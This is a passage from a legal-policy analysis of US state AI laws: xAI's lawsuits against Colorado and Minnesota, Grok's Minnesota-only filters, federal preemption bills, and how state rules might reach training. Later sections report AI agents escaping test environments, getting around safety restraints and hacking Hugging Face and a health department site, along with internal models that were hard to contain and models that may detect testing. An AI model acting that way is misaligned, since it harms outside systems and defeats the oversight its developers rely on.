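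| SB 24-205 (Colorado, repealed) | Developer does business in the state and the decision affects a resident | Developer owes a duty of care over decisions made anywhere | High for decisions outside Colorado, low for those inside |

SB 53 is more open to challenge on its wording than Colorado's law was, because it has no territorial clause. Fining a developer with no tie to California would come close to what footnote 1 describes, but California could avoid the problem by enforcing the law only against companies based in the state or serving customers there.

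Colorado's SB 24-205 was more vulnerable than California's SB 53 to a challenge from a developer that already sells in every state. SB 53 does not make such a developer liable for what a clinic in Utah does with its model. Its burden is also easier to defend under Pike balancing, because it requires little beyond what the leading companies were already doing. California's legislature also made findings to support its law, which xAI says Colorado's did not.

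The territorial clause in New York's RAISE Act protects it better, but the word "operating" is the clause's weak point. If a developer in another country publishes a model's weights and an unrelated New York company runs them, the model is operating in New York even though the developer has sold nothing there. That developer would have a stronger basis for xAI's argument than xAI does, because xAI has customers in Colorado.

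## Minnesota's ban on AI nude images and the state-specific version of Grok

xAI has also sued Minnesota, this time over what Grok produces rather than how xAI made it. Minnesota's HF 1606 bans services that turn a picture of a real person into a realistic nude. It took effect on August 1, 2026, and xAI soon told a federal court that it had changed Grok for users in Minnesota. xAI's headquarters are in another state, so Minnesota's hold on the company comes from its users there.

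### What HF 1606 forbids

Minnesota's act (*Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*) prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service from letting a user "nudify" an image or video with it, or from doing so on the user's behalf. To nudify is to alter or generate an image so that it shows an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show, realistically enough that a reasonable person would believe it. The act also bans advertising services that nudify.

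Minnesota's ban exempts services that require a human creator to apply substantial technological or artistic skill in controlling the result, as Davis and Pampuch (2026) explain in *Nudification technology*, a summary for the Minnesota House. The exemption therefore probably protects a company that sells photo-editing software if a user spends an afternoon painting a nude body onto a photo, but not a company whose chatbot makes such an image from one typed sentence.

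The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, so a user who makes ten images could expose the company to $5 million. The maximum for each violation is a hundred times the highest fixed damages under Illinois's biometric law. The person in the picture can also sue for up to three times their actual losses, plus punitive damages. The act does not require intent on the company's part.

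Minnesota lawmakers passed the ban by 197 votes to 1. Before the vote, three women told lawmakers that a man they knew and trusted had used AI to make sexual images of them and dozens of others. The lawmakers also received an estimate that one AI tool had produced about 3 million realistic sexualized images in its first 11 days, including 23,000 of children. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office identifies the tool as Grok in *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026).

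The act does not require the user to be in Minnesota. Its only reference to location gives courts jurisdiction over a private suit if either party lives in the state. Suppose a man in Dallas uses Grok to undress a photo of a woman in Duluth. Under the act's wording, xAI has broken Minnesota law and she can sue in Minnesota, although xAI could argue that the Constitution denies a Minnesota court power over it. Blocking the feature for users in Minnesota would not protect her, because the man used it in Texas.

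### What xAI says it changed

xAI already had rules against such images. Its acceptable-use policy prohibits nudifying real people everywhere. In January 2026, after sexualized images made with Grok had alarmed regulators in several countries, it limited image editing for all users and blocked some images in places where they were illegal, as France 24 (2026) reported. xAI therefore seems to have had a way of applying different rules in different places more than six months before Minnesota's law took effect.

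xAI says it disabled the nudification capability of Grok Imagine, its image and video tool, for users in Minnesota and added other restrictions there. It also reported that its moderation of image-editing prompts from the state rose by more than 10%, according to *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026). If xAI's filters had been stopping 200 of every 1,000 edits, for example, a 10% rise would bring the number to about 220. The figure does not show how many of the additional edits were attempts to undress someone and how many were harmless, such as ordinary beach pictures.

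xAI had a reason to stress these changes, because it was trying to show that the law was hurting it. But the same changes weakened its request for emergency relief, so it had little to gain by inventing them. Outsiders could check by sending Grok the same prompts from Minnesota and Wisconsin, as researchers did with privacy links on websites.

The increase also suggests that xAI enforces its policy more strictly in Minnesota than elsewhere. If the usual filters had already stopped everything the state bans, the new ones would have had little left to catch. Grok either lets through more prohibited images in other states or now refuses more permitted ones in Minnesota, and it probably does both.

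### What the change cost, and whether it spread

xAI told the court that changing Grok could cost it money and users, but it does not seem to have put a number on either. The state's lawyers, in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), complained that xAI had given no concrete evidence of the size of the loss. Its whole record consisted of one declaration and a copy of a policy. They argued that the loss must be small, because xAI's own declaration described an image-editing feature that it could deactivate selectively.

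There is no sign that xAI extended the Minnesota restrictions to other states. The January limits applied to everyone, but they predated the Minnesota restrictions and followed pressure from many governments at once.

The model of the firm's choice predicts this result. Keeping two versions of Grok takes little extra work because xAI can already vary its filters by location. The main drawback of complying is that it annoys users whose edits Grok refuses. This drawback grows with the number of users affected, and applying the Minnesota restrictions nationwide would affect more than fifty times as many people. xAI made the same choice as Google and Ring, which had withheld face recognition from Illinois.

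### How Grok can tell who is in Minnesota

An online service usually locates a user by looking up her internet address in a database that matches blocks of addresses to places. These databases identify countries well but states less reliably, particularly for phones, because a carrier may connect a customer in Minnesota to the internet through equipment in Chicago. An app can ask for the phone's location, which is much more precise, but the user can refuse. A billing address shows where a paying customer lives, but she may be in another state when she uses the service. Ticong does not report which of these methods xAI uses.

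A service can mistake which state a user is in. Moorhead, Minnesota, is across a river from Fargo, North Dakota, so some people in Fargo might get the Minnesota version and some in Moorhead the ordinary one. Users can also mislead the service on purpose. A student in Minneapolis who wants to make a nude image from a classmate's photo can use a virtual private network, which passes his traffic through a computer somewhere else, to appear to be in Wisconsin within a minute.

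The act makes no exception for honest mistakes about location, and a penalty of up to $500,000 per use makes even rare mistakes expensive. Suppose people in Minnesota make a million image edits a month and xAI locates 99% of them correctly. The other 10,000 go through the ordinary filters. If those filters let through one realistic nude of a real person in every 10,000 edits, location errors lead to one violation a month, and xAI risks up to $6 million a year in penalties.

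In the model, these penalties are part of the cost of keeping two versions. If they were high enough, xAI would do better to apply the Minnesota filters everywhere, or at least to anyone who could plausibly be in Minnesota. But the state would have to find out about the images before it could impose penalties, and more than half of victims do not know who made the images of them, according to testimony the state cited.

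### The lawsuit so far

xAI sued on July 27, 2026, and asked two days later for an order stopping enforcement before August 1. Judge Donovan Frank refused on July 31. Frank (2026), in *Order*, pointed out that xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law, which suggested that the harm was not immediate. He had told the two sides to try to agree on an arrangement until he could hear the case on a normal schedule, but they failed, so he set a hearing for August 19.

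To get a preliminary injunction, xAI had to show, among other things, that it would probably suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that money could not later make up for. The state replied that lost revenue doesn't count. It also compared xAI with the challengers of a Minnesota ban on prediction markets that was due to take effect on the same day. Those challengers had all sued by early June, in time to get a ruling in July.

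The Justice Department supported xAI with a statement of interest, which lets it give its views without joining the case. It did not explicitly ask for the injunction, according to Gizmodo's *DOJ Throws Support Behind xAI’s Fight Against Minnesota AI Nudification Ban*.

Frank refused the injunction on September 4. He again held xAI's delay against it and found that the balance of harms tipped "steeply in favor of the State". The Minnesota version of Grok also counted against the company, Ticong reports, because xAI had already modified the tools by the time Frank ruled. A company that has switched off a feature is less likely to be fined for it. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) notes that Frank did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment.

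xAI appealed the same day. It also asked Frank to suspend the law during the appeal, and he refused that too, as Miller (2026) reported in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*. On October 2, the Eighth Circuit granted what Frank had denied. Its order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), which relays a CBS report.

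The order is hard to interpret because the same court had ruled against a plaintiff for delay eight months earlier. In that case, the Eighth Circuit upheld the denial of an injunction against Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes because the state legislator seeking it had waited 16 months after the ban passed (Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026)). Perhaps the judges thought three months was a forgivable delay, or found xAI's speech claim strong enough to outweigh it. Because the order gave no reasons, it is weak evidence of how the appeal will end.

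xAI had asked Frank to bar enforcement only against itself, so other companies may still have to comply during the pause. The suit names only the attorney general, so people who appear in the images can probably still sue xAI. By early October, no court had ruled on whether the law is constitutional, and the state said it would keep defending the law.

### A speech claim and no extraterritorial claim

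xAI's case rests on the First Amendment. It argues that the ban singles out images by their content and covers far too many of them, including shirtless men, people in swimwear, and satire. One of its examples, which Gizmodo describes, is an AI image of Governor Pritzker of Illinois and Chris Christie, the former governor of New Jersey, as sumo wrestlers. xAI also objects that it would be liable for what users do even if it has safeguards in place, and that other state and federal laws already deal with the harm.

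The state replies that the act regulates a tool rather than speech, and that anyone may still make the same picture by hand. It argues that the other laws apply too late because they depend on someone finding an existing image. It also says parody is exempt, since the act covers only images that a reasonable person would believe. This last argument seems to overlook satire that looks real, such as a picture of a shirtless politician.

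xAI's ability to make a state-specific version also matters for the speech claim. If a court applies its strictest test, Minnesota must show that it chose the least restrictive way of preventing the harm. The state argues that it did, because xAI can switch off the offending feature and leave the rest of Grok alone.

xAI did not bring a dormant Commerce Clause claim. This is surprising, because it had accused Colorado of regulating beyond its borders only a few months earlier, and the Eighth Circuit, which ruled against Minnesota's drug-price law in 2025, is probably the best court in the country for that argument. HF 1606 also has no territorial clause.

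The Minnesota version of Grok may help explain the choice. xAI could hardly argue that Minnesota was forcing it to change its product nationwide after telling the court that it had changed the product only for Minnesota. A Commerce Clause win might also have protected xAI only from claims over images made by people in other states, while a broad free speech win could invalidate the whole ban. The Commerce Clause argument would be much stronger if Minnesota tried to fine xAI for a picture that one Texan had made of another. The case of the woman in Duluth is harder because the harm reaches Minnesota, although the user and the company are elsewhere.

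### Filters around an unchanged model

HF 1606 regulates outputs, so a company can comply without changing how it trains its model or what it offers in other states. Grok's service can estimate where a user is and, if the user is in Minnesota, turn off the editing of uploaded photos, refuse prompts that ask for nudity, or have a second program inspect each picture before the user sees it. A user in Iowa would get the same model with the usual filters.

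A state-specific version works only while the developer runs the model on its own computers. A company that publishes the weights of an image model cannot control which filters people use after downloading it. It could refuse downloads from Minnesota, but copies would soon be available from other websites. To prevent nude images more reliably, it would have to make the model itself bad at producing them, which would change the model for everyone.

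## Federal attempts to displace state AI laws

The Justice Department has backed xAI in its lawsuits against Colorado and Minnesota, but displacing state AI laws one lawsuit at a time is slow. Congress could displace them with a single statute. It has considered several proposals since 2025 without passing one, and President Trump has tried to achieve part of the same result through an executive order.

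### Who can displace a state law

The Constitution makes valid federal statutes supreme over state law, so Congress can displace, or preempt, a state's AI rules by saying so in a statute. It can also take back a power it once gave a state, as it tried to do with the waivers that let California set its own car emissions standards. Even when a federal statute doesn't mention state law, courts will strike down a state rule that makes the statute impossible to obey or seriously obstructs its purpose. Federal agencies can preempt state law by regulation, but only where Congress has given them authority over the subject.

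An executive order directs only federal agencies. The president can order them to sue a state or put conditions on the state's federal grants, but a judge decides the lawsuit, and an agency generally needs authority from Congress to impose the conditions. If a developer stopped following SB 53 because the president disapproved of it, California could still fine the developer.

### The moratorium of 2025

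Congress first tried preemption in a budget bill. R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (2025) explains that one provision would have stopped states and cities for ten years from enforcing laws aimed specifically at AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. A compromise version cut the period to five years, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

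Opposition to preemption is less firm than the vote suggests. The moratorium would have suspended state rules without replacing them with federal ones. John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar all voted to remove it, yet by September 2026 they were negotiating a Senate bill that would override state AI laws and impose federal duties on developers.

### The executive order of December 2025

Trump signed his order on December 11, 2025. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the order's main parts. In it, Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state laws that were more than "minimally burdensome", and told the Commerce Department to list problematic ones. He also threatened to restrict broadband and other grants to states with AI laws. The White House said it would not target laws that prevent fraud or protect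 consumers and children.

The attorney general created the task force on January 9, 2026. Her memo, the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), directs it to challenge laws that "unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce", that existing federal regulations preempt, or that are "otherwise unlawful". The first two grounds are weak against the frontier AI laws, because an interstate commerce claim would have to overcome *Ross* and hardly any federal regulations on frontier AI exist that a state law could conflict with. The third ground could include a free speech claim, which might be stronger against a law that requires companies to publish information.

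In mid-June, the Associated Press reported no indication that the White House had gone to court against a state AI law or withheld money under the order. But the Justice Department had already joined xAI's suit against Colorado, so the statement about going to court was right only for suits that the government started itself. The department does not appear to have challenged SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. In both Colorado and Minnesota, it acted after a company had already sued. The companies best placed to sue over the frontier laws include OpenAI and Anthropic, which supported some of those laws.

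The Justice Department announced another AI task force in November 2026. The group coordinates criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026).

Withholding a grant would not displace a state law either, because developers would still have the same duties under it. The state could also argue in court that Congress never authorized the condition, and the 99 to 1 vote would help its case. It is unclear whether any state has lost money because of the Commerce Department's list since June.

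In July 2026, the administration also issued a proposal against state AI laws that it considers ideological. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that the proposal specifically mentioned Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, although Colorado had already repealed it.

Political pressure may have achieved more than the order's legal provisions. In Utah, a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican, died in the state senate after the administration sent a letter opposing it. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia then ousted a sitting senator and will join the senate. Elsewhere the pressure has had less effect. The Associated Press found that state lawmakers, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and Illinois adopted SB 315 seven months after the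 order.

### Two House bills and a Senate draft

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would bar state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, as quoted in eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office lists general laws, common-law claims such as negligence, and laws on the use or deployment of AI among the things states would keep.

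In exchange, the draft would impose federal duties much like those in the three frontier laws and require audits by federally licensed organizations. The audit section would also end after three years, according to *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). House Democrats' commission on AI publicly opposed the draft within hours, according to *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (DLA Piper, 2026).

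The sponsors introduced a narrower successor, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. Its text, in Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), would preempt state catastrophic-risk requirements for AI developers on disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. This preemption has no end date. The sponsors' summary, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws the bill targets.

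The bill forbids states to "adopt or enforce" laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers. California could still argue that this ban does not cover SB 53, because the law is already in force and so imposes nothing new. The word "enforce" and the sponsors' summary both count against that reading, but Congress could avoid the dispute by deleting "new".

The federal duties would be stricter than the state ones in several ways. The maximum fine would be $1 million per day for each violation. A company would count as a large frontier developer if, over the previous three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion developing AI. A startup with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI development spending would therefore need a published framework and a yearly audit under federal law, while the state laws would not treat it as large. State attorneys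 general could opt in to receive reports and sue for the federal fines.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the bill as pending in a House committee in early September. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

The Senate negotiators' draft would go further. Developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, so it was impossible to tell which state laws the draft would override.

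The federal government has already shown that it can keep a model off the market. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

### Where development ends and use begins

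The two House bills use different tests for which state laws they would displace. The June draft's test depends on whether a law regulates a model's development or what happens after deployment, while the FRONTIER Act's depends on the law's subject. Four existing state rules illustrate how much the choice of test matters.

| State rule | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework (SB 53) | Blocked for three years | Blocked |
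| Outside audit (SB 315) | Blocked for three years | Blocked |
| Training-data disclosure (AB 2013) | Probably blocked for three years | Survives |
| Ban on nude images of real people (HF 1606) | Survives in most cases | Survives |

Most activities covered by a safety framework, such as testing and securing unreleased weights, are plainly development. Internal use is harder to classify. The Future of Privacy Forum describes the June draft as preserving state laws on activities *after* deployment, an exemption that would not cover a model the developer has only used internally. California might try to keep at least its transparency report requirement, since those reports are due at deployment. Illinois's audit requirement would be displaced along with the framework requirement, because the auditor mainly checks whether the developer followed its framework.

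AB 2013 is the hardest case of the four under the June draft, because offering a system to Californians triggers a duty to describe its development. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office counted AB 2013 among the laws the draft would preempt. The FRONTIER Act would not preempt it, because a summary of copyrighted or personal data has little to do with catastrophic risk.

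Minnesota's ban concerns what a service lets people do, so xAI could not easily call it a rule about development, especially since xAI complied by using filters. A company that publishes an image model's weights would have a better argument, because complying might require training the model differently. The Future of Privacy Forum similarly argues that chatbot laws become harder to classify once they require changes to training, testing or design before release.

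The June draft could also allow some market-access rules. Suppose California replaced an audit requirement like SB 315's with a rule that nobody may offer Californians a frontier model without an independent audit. The state would argue that it was regulating the offer, which the draft allows. A court might reject that argument despite the rule's wording, but the developer could not be sure that it would. The same approach would fail under the FRONTIER Act, which preempts audit requirements about catastrophic risk whether they apply to training or to sales.

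The FRONTIER Act would expressly preempt state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports, but not a ban on releasing dangerous models, such as the one New York removed from the RAISE Act. A developer challenging such a ban would have to argue that it obstructed the federal scheme. The bill might therefore block a state's reporting rules but leave judges to decide whether a much stricter rule is valid.

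### General laws that apply to AI

Both House bills exempt laws that apply to business in general. LawAI warns that experts don't agree on what "generally applicable" means in AI preemption, beyond the idea that such laws do not single out AI.

Ordinary consumer protection law should qualify, and states have begun to use it. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in their own courts for deceptively marketing ChatGPT as safe while accelerating its safety testing, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*. A ruling for the states on this claim would not dictate how OpenAI tests its models, but a developer that faced large penalties for overstating its testing might test more, and would probably do so for models it sells everywhere. Congress could therefore preempt all three frontier laws and still leave states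 with some influence over development.

### One national rule or several state ones

Supporters of preemption want to avoid a "fifty-state patchwork," as Representative Scott Peters, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, calls it in a statement on Capitol Releases. The three frontier laws do not conflict so far, but conflicts might arise if more states pass laws. For example, one state might require a developer to publish the results of a biological weapons test, while another might forbid publication because the results could help an attacker.

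Supporters of preemption also have a democratic argument. When a developer writes one safety framework for the whole country, people in Ohio live with a policy shaped by legislators in Sacramento whom they cannot vote out. For catastrophic risks, which cross state lines, this is a strong reason to prefer federal law. Congress can also regulate a training run in Texas directly, without relying on the developer's wish to sell to Californians.

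Part of the argument for state action is that no federal statute exists to take its place. State laws have also given Congress a model. The Future of Privacy Forum finds that the June draft closely follows the three state frontier laws in its provisions on frameworks, transparency reports and incident reporting. The draft left out the developer registration that New York and Illinois require, but the FRONTIER Act added a federal registry a few weeks later.

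The FRONTIER Act gives the Commerce Department 180 days to write minimum requirements for frameworks and rules for licensing auditors, but its preemption clause does not say that state laws stay in force in the meantime. Some who welcomed the bill's narrower preemption want the state laws to stand until the federal replacements are ready, according to statements on Capitol Releases.

If Congress acted soon, it would also cut the state trials short. Passing the June draft's clause in early 2027 would delay Illinois's first audits from 2028 to 2030, and the FRONTIER Act would prevent them entirely. Federal audits would also provide evidence, but with only one set of rules in force, it would be harder to tell whether another would have worked better.

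## Whether training escapes conditions on sale

The June draft in Congress would bar state rules on developing AI models but let states keep rules on using them. Some critics of state AI laws think the Constitution already draws a similar line. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, argue that Congress should govern the national AI market and that states should police harmful uses within their borders. They wrote for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups. On their view, Minnesota may regulate what Grok draws for a user in Minneapolis but should let Congress regulate how xAI trains it.

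### Why training might be out of reach

A condition on sale applies when a company offers a model to customers, after most of the training is over. The developer may have done that training anywhere. Josephson noted in 2022 that Google had no data centers in California but two just across the border in Nevada.

A customer can't tell much about training from the finished model. Two models may give the same answers even if one developer guarded its weights closely and the other kept them on a poorly secured server. Developers usually published how much computing power they had used, so Josephson thought a state could easily find out, but OpenAI withheld the figure for GPT-4 the following year.

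A model can also do harm before anyone buys it, because a thief could copy its weights or it could escape from a test. Walker and Lotz (2026), in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, describe incidents in which OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, got around safety restraints. In one, agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and in another, an agent gained unauthorized access to an Australian health department site. By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic behavior. Most of those examined so far are not known to have caused real-world harm. A ban on selling a model in Florida does not cover an agent that the developer runs for itself in another state.

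### What the pork case answers

The first three objections applied to pork too. California can still bar the sale of bacon because of how a farmer in Iowa housed the sow, and a state could bar the sale of a model on the same principle. The car and chemical cases help less here because those rules mostly cover things officials can measure in the product.

The pork case doesn't help California address harm that occurs before a sale. California loses little by ignoring a farm whose meat never leaves Iowa, but a model that never leaves a company in Texas could still attack a hospital's computers in Sacramento. California has more reason to worry about the model, but a condition on sale gives it no power over either the model or the farm.

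Pork production is also easier to divide between markets than an AI model is. Perault and Ramaswamy note that the farmers in *Ross* could convert all their farms, convert some of them, or stop selling in California. They argue that startups have the fewest such options because they can't easily keep a product out of one state. The heaviest duties in the frontier AI laws apply only to large companies, but when a rule concerns pretraining, even the largest developer has trouble doing the equivalent of converting only some farms.

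### One training run for every market

A developer can copy a trained model's weights to serve customers in every state at almost no extra cost. If one state's rule requires different pretraining, the developer has to pay for a second pretraining run to make a separate version for that state.

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion a year pretraining a new model and earns $300 million a year from customers in one state. The table uses the same amounts as the heater example: the costs of complying everywhere (u), complying in the state alone (c), and keeping two versions (s).

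| State rule | u | c | s | c + s | What the developer does (R = 300) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove recipes for nerve agents from the training data | 20 | 20 | 1,000 | 1,020 | Complies everywhere |
| Train only on licensed text | 400 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 | Leaves the state |
| Refuse to edit photos of real people | 60 | 3 | 1 | 4 | Makes a state-specific version |

*Amounts in millions of dollars a year.*

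Licenses cost $100 million in this example. The resulting model is also weaker, so the developer loses another $300 million in sales elsewhere to rivals that ignore the state. The photo rule mainly annoys the developer's customers, and the developer can use a filter to limit that to one state.

A rule on pretraining therefore tends either to change the model for everyone or to drive the developer out of the state's market. Post-training is easier to divide, since a developer can copy the pretrained weights and adjust one copy for California. It must then test and run two models, but it pays for pretraining only once. This is why Siegmann and Anderljung emphasize how early the versions must diverge.

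### Josephson's predictions

Josephson estimated that an AI rule on training data had about an 80% chance of spreading from California, and a rule based on the computing power used in training about a 20% chance.

Josephson's data rule would require certain safety features in any model trained on Californians' personal information. People rarely say where they live when they post online, and a Californian may be posting from Oregon. Developers therefore can't remove all Californians' data from a trillion-word dataset, wherever they train. Josephson added that developers collect data so early that making a second version would cost too much.

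That last step doesn't follow, because the data determines which models the rule covers, but the cost of a second version depends on the safety features the rule requires. If the rule requires filters on answers, a developer can turn them on only for Californians, as xAI did in Minnesota. California could try to prevent this by requiring the filters in Texas as well, but it would then be regulating sales in Texas, which is close to what footnote 1 of *Ross* describes. The 80% estimate seems reasonable only if developers have to add the safety features during pretraining.

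The 20% estimate now looks too low. Josephson gave it partly because he saw no public demand for such a rule. He had searched for about an hour without finding any serious discussion of regulating models by size. Three states have since passed laws that cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

His other reason was that developers save copies of the weights during training, so a company could offer Californians an earlier, weaker copy saved before the model crossed the threshold. This wouldn't work under SB 53, which covers a company once it starts training a large enough model, whatever it sells to Californians. It would also make little sense for a company to give its customers in the largest state a worse product to avoid writing a framework and some reports.

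### Four ways to write the rule

A state that wants to influence training can choose among four designs.

| Design | Stage it reaches | How to check compliance | Closest precedent | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on how the developer trained the model | Training, if the developer later offers the model in the state | Auditors examine data and training records | Proposition 12 | Developers can't cheaply divide pretraining |
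| Disclosure about training | Training, after the fact | Employees' reports, records from lawsuits | AB 2013, emissions reports | Developers can train as before |
| Duty on companies that do business in the state | Any stage, including internal use | Filings, audits, incident reports | SB 253, and SB 53 if courts require a link to California | Companies with no business there; orders about conduct elsewhere |
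| Ban on release until the model passes tests | The finished model | The state or an approved laboratory runs the tests | Car certification | Anything that happens before release |

A law of the first kind might forbid offering Californians a frontier model unless the developer removed recipes for nerve agents from the training data. Asking the model for a recipe would prove little, because the developer may have trained it on the recipes and then taught it to refuse. An auditor would have to search the dataset and check that the developer used it to train the model. To check this, the auditor could take two copies of the weights saved an hour apart, repeat that hour of training, and see whether the result closely matches the later copy. This could expose a developer that handed over the wrong dataset, but only for the hours the auditor repeats.

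The state would also have to give notice. Farmers had about five years between the vote on Proposition 12 and full enforcement to build new pens. A developer can't reliably remove a document's influence from a trained model, so if the rule applied to existing models, the developer would have to retrain or withdraw them. The state could apply the rule only to training runs that start after a certain date, but older models would then stay on sale. Even with notice, the developer could bring a claim under Pike balancing. Four justices would have let the pork producers' Pike claim go ahead, and Perault and Ramaswamy say that a 9.2% cost increase was one of the justices' reasons. A second pretraining run would raise a developer's costs by much more.

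A disclosure law is easier to defend but does less to change training. Perault and Ramaswamy object that such laws make a company in Seattle or Austin publish information about decisions its staff made there. The Ninth Circuit has let California demand reports on companies' own emissions in other states, though the ruling was about free speech rather than interstate trade. Officials can't easily tell whether a summary of training data is true, so they depend on employees who come forward or on a lawsuit that forces the company to hand over its records. Disclosure might still change training if customers reacted to it as they do to cancer warnings, but a description as vague as "public internet data" gives them very little to react to.

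The third design regulates the company instead of the model. If a developer sells anything in the state, the state can ask how it trains all its models and what it does with them internally. Because this duty depends on the developer's own business in the state, it avoids two problems that Perault and Ramaswamy raise. They say AB 1018, a California bill that had no territorial limit, could cover a developer in Washington State that trains its model there and never does business in California. They also say New York's RAISE Act could cover a developer because another company uses its model in New York.

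The third design is weak because doing business in a state doesn't give the state control over everything a company does. Minnesota ran into this problem when it tried to regulate coin dealers' trades in other states. Illinois can probably make a developer with Illinois customers report how it uses an unreleased model in Texas, but it would have much more trouble limiting what the Texas staff may do with that model.

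A ban on release until the model passes tests is closest to an ordinary product rule. The developer could train however it liked, although it would probably train with the tests in mind. It could also release the model in other states while it waited for approval, which makes the ban easier to defend under Pike balancing but limits its effect. The ban could still face a free speech challenge, because a developer would argue that releasing a model is speech, and courts are very suspicious of laws that require permission to speak. The tests might also miss something, particularly if the model can detect testing.

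### Models that never leave the company

The hardest case for all four designs is a model that the developer uses but never releases. This case may soon be common. On November 24, 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and some have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

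A condition on sale does nothing about a developer's internal use of a model and may make things worse. If a model fails a state's release test, the developer can still use it to write software or design the next model. The risk of theft or escape remains, and the public doesn't get the transparency report that the developer would have published at release.

A state's options depend on whether the company sells something else there. Suppose a Texas developer sells a chatbot to Californians and keeps a stronger model for its own researchers. California can use the third design and require the company to report risks from the stronger model. The company has a reason to obey because it wants to keep its chatbot customers. SB 53 already requires large developers to send summaries of such risks, but New York's law wouldn't cover the stronger model if it never left Texas.

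The first design might also reach the stronger model if the developer used it to make the chatbot. Developers often train one model on another's outputs, a method called distillation that Perault and Ramaswamy describe as pervasive. The stronger model is then part of how the developer made the chatbot, much as the sow's stall is part of how a farmer produced the bacon. A state could bar sale of the chatbot unless the developer had kept the stronger model secure while using it to produce training data. No court has considered such a rule. It also wouldn't cover unrelated uses of the stronger model, such as trading shares for the developer.

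If a developer sells nothing in California, the state has no market access to withhold. An investment firm in Connecticut, for example, might train a frontier model only to trade shares on its own account. California could prosecute or sue the firm if the model broke into computers in Sacramento, but it would be applying ordinary law after the harm, not requiring safety measures in advance. Connecticut could regulate the firm because it is based there, as California can with OpenAI and Anthropic whether or not they release a model. Congress could regulate the firm wherever in the country it was based.

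Few frontier developers are likely to give up sales altogether, because they need revenue to cover the cost of training. A company that keeps its best model internal will usually still sell weaker ones, so most states will have some leverage over the company.

### Europe's exemption for research

The European Union's AI Act has the same problem. As Gmeiner explains, it applies to any provider that wants to serve users in the Union, wherever the provider is based. But the Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before the provider puts it on the market or into service.

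By mid-October, the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Both companies had disclosed that agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the exemption places such testing outside the law. The Commission seems unconvinced, since it planned to open formal investigations as soon as December, according to Reuters, which cited a Bloomberg report of December 4.

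The lawyers have a good argument if a company was testing a model it had never released, because the exemption describes that situation. The Commission could reply that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and that an agent inside another company's servers is in those conditions. But that limit seems to be meant for planned trials, and nobody planned for the agents to escape. A better argument for the Commission is that the Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess risks that arise from developing them, a duty that would mean very little if everything before release were exempt.

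The exemption would matter less if the agents ran on models the companies already sold in Europe. The Commission's case is weakest for a model that stays internal permanently. The three American frontier laws carry small fines, but they have no similar exemption for a company's own testing, so they may apply to internal models that the EU's law does not cover.

### Florida's attempt to stop development

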